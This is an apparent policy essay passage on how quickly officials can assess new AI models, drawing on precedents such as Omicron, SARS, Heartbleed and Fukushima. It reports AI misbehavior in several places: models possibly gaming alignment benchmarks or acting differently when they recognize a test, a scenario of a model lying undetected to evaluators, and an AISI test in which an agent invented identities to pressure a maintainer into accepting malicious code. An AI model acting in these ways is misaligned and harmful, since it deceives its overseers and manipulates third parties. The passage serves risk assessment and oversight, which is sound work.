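If officials only want to know how much better a new model is at something testers already measure, the estimates of Omicron's growth advantage are a good guide, and so is CAISI's ranking of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In both cases experts had a working test and a baseline, and within days they had correctly identified the direction of the difference and roughly estimated its size. The comparison holds until the best models solve nearly every task in the test.

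If a model does something that nobody had thought to test for, SARS and January 2020 are closer precedents. The SARS laboratories had samples from the start but still began by investigating the wrong family of viruses. Before an AI team could design a test, it would have to work out what the new ability was and whether it came from the model or its tools. Running a thousand copies of the model doesn't help until somebody knows what to test for.

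Letting more people test a possible threat may be the fastest way to assess it, as it was when Cloudflare issued its public challenge over Heartbleed. Governments could hardly invite the public to test a model that might help make weapons, but they could let more cleared experts test it. OpenAI's mathematics results were also unfamiliar, and people could assess them quickly only because a way to check proofs already existed.

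Questions about a model's tendencies, meaning what it is inclined to do rather than what it can do, are the hardest to match to a precedent. The nearest is probably Fukushima, where engineers had to infer the state of melted cores they could not see, using gauges that shared the same weakness. Tests of a model's behavior may also share a weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

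There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Wasil and colleagues describe this difficulty in a 2024 scenario, where a model that speeds up AI research behaves like a helpful assistant and the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying.

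It is hard to generalize from a single incident of bad behavior by an AI model. In the worst episode during AISI's hacking tests, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped its tests and cut off access to the models on the day it found the problem, Pinsent Masons reports. But AISI had disabled some safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, so the episode can't show how often the same models would behave this way for ordinary users. To find out, investigators would need to rerun the models under different conditions, which requires the developer's help. In July 2026, METR proposed which questions investigators should ask in such cases and what access they would need.

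For now, the most reliable way to limit the risk from a model's tendencies is to show that it could not do much damage even if it tried. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely on these grounds. SAGE reasoned similarly in 2011, when it assumed the worst about the Fukushima reactors and found that Tokyo would still be safe. But SAGE could rely on Tokyo's fixed distance from the plant, whereas an AI model's abilities can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A jump in capability could therefore remove the main reason for thinking a model safe just when officials most needed to rely on it.
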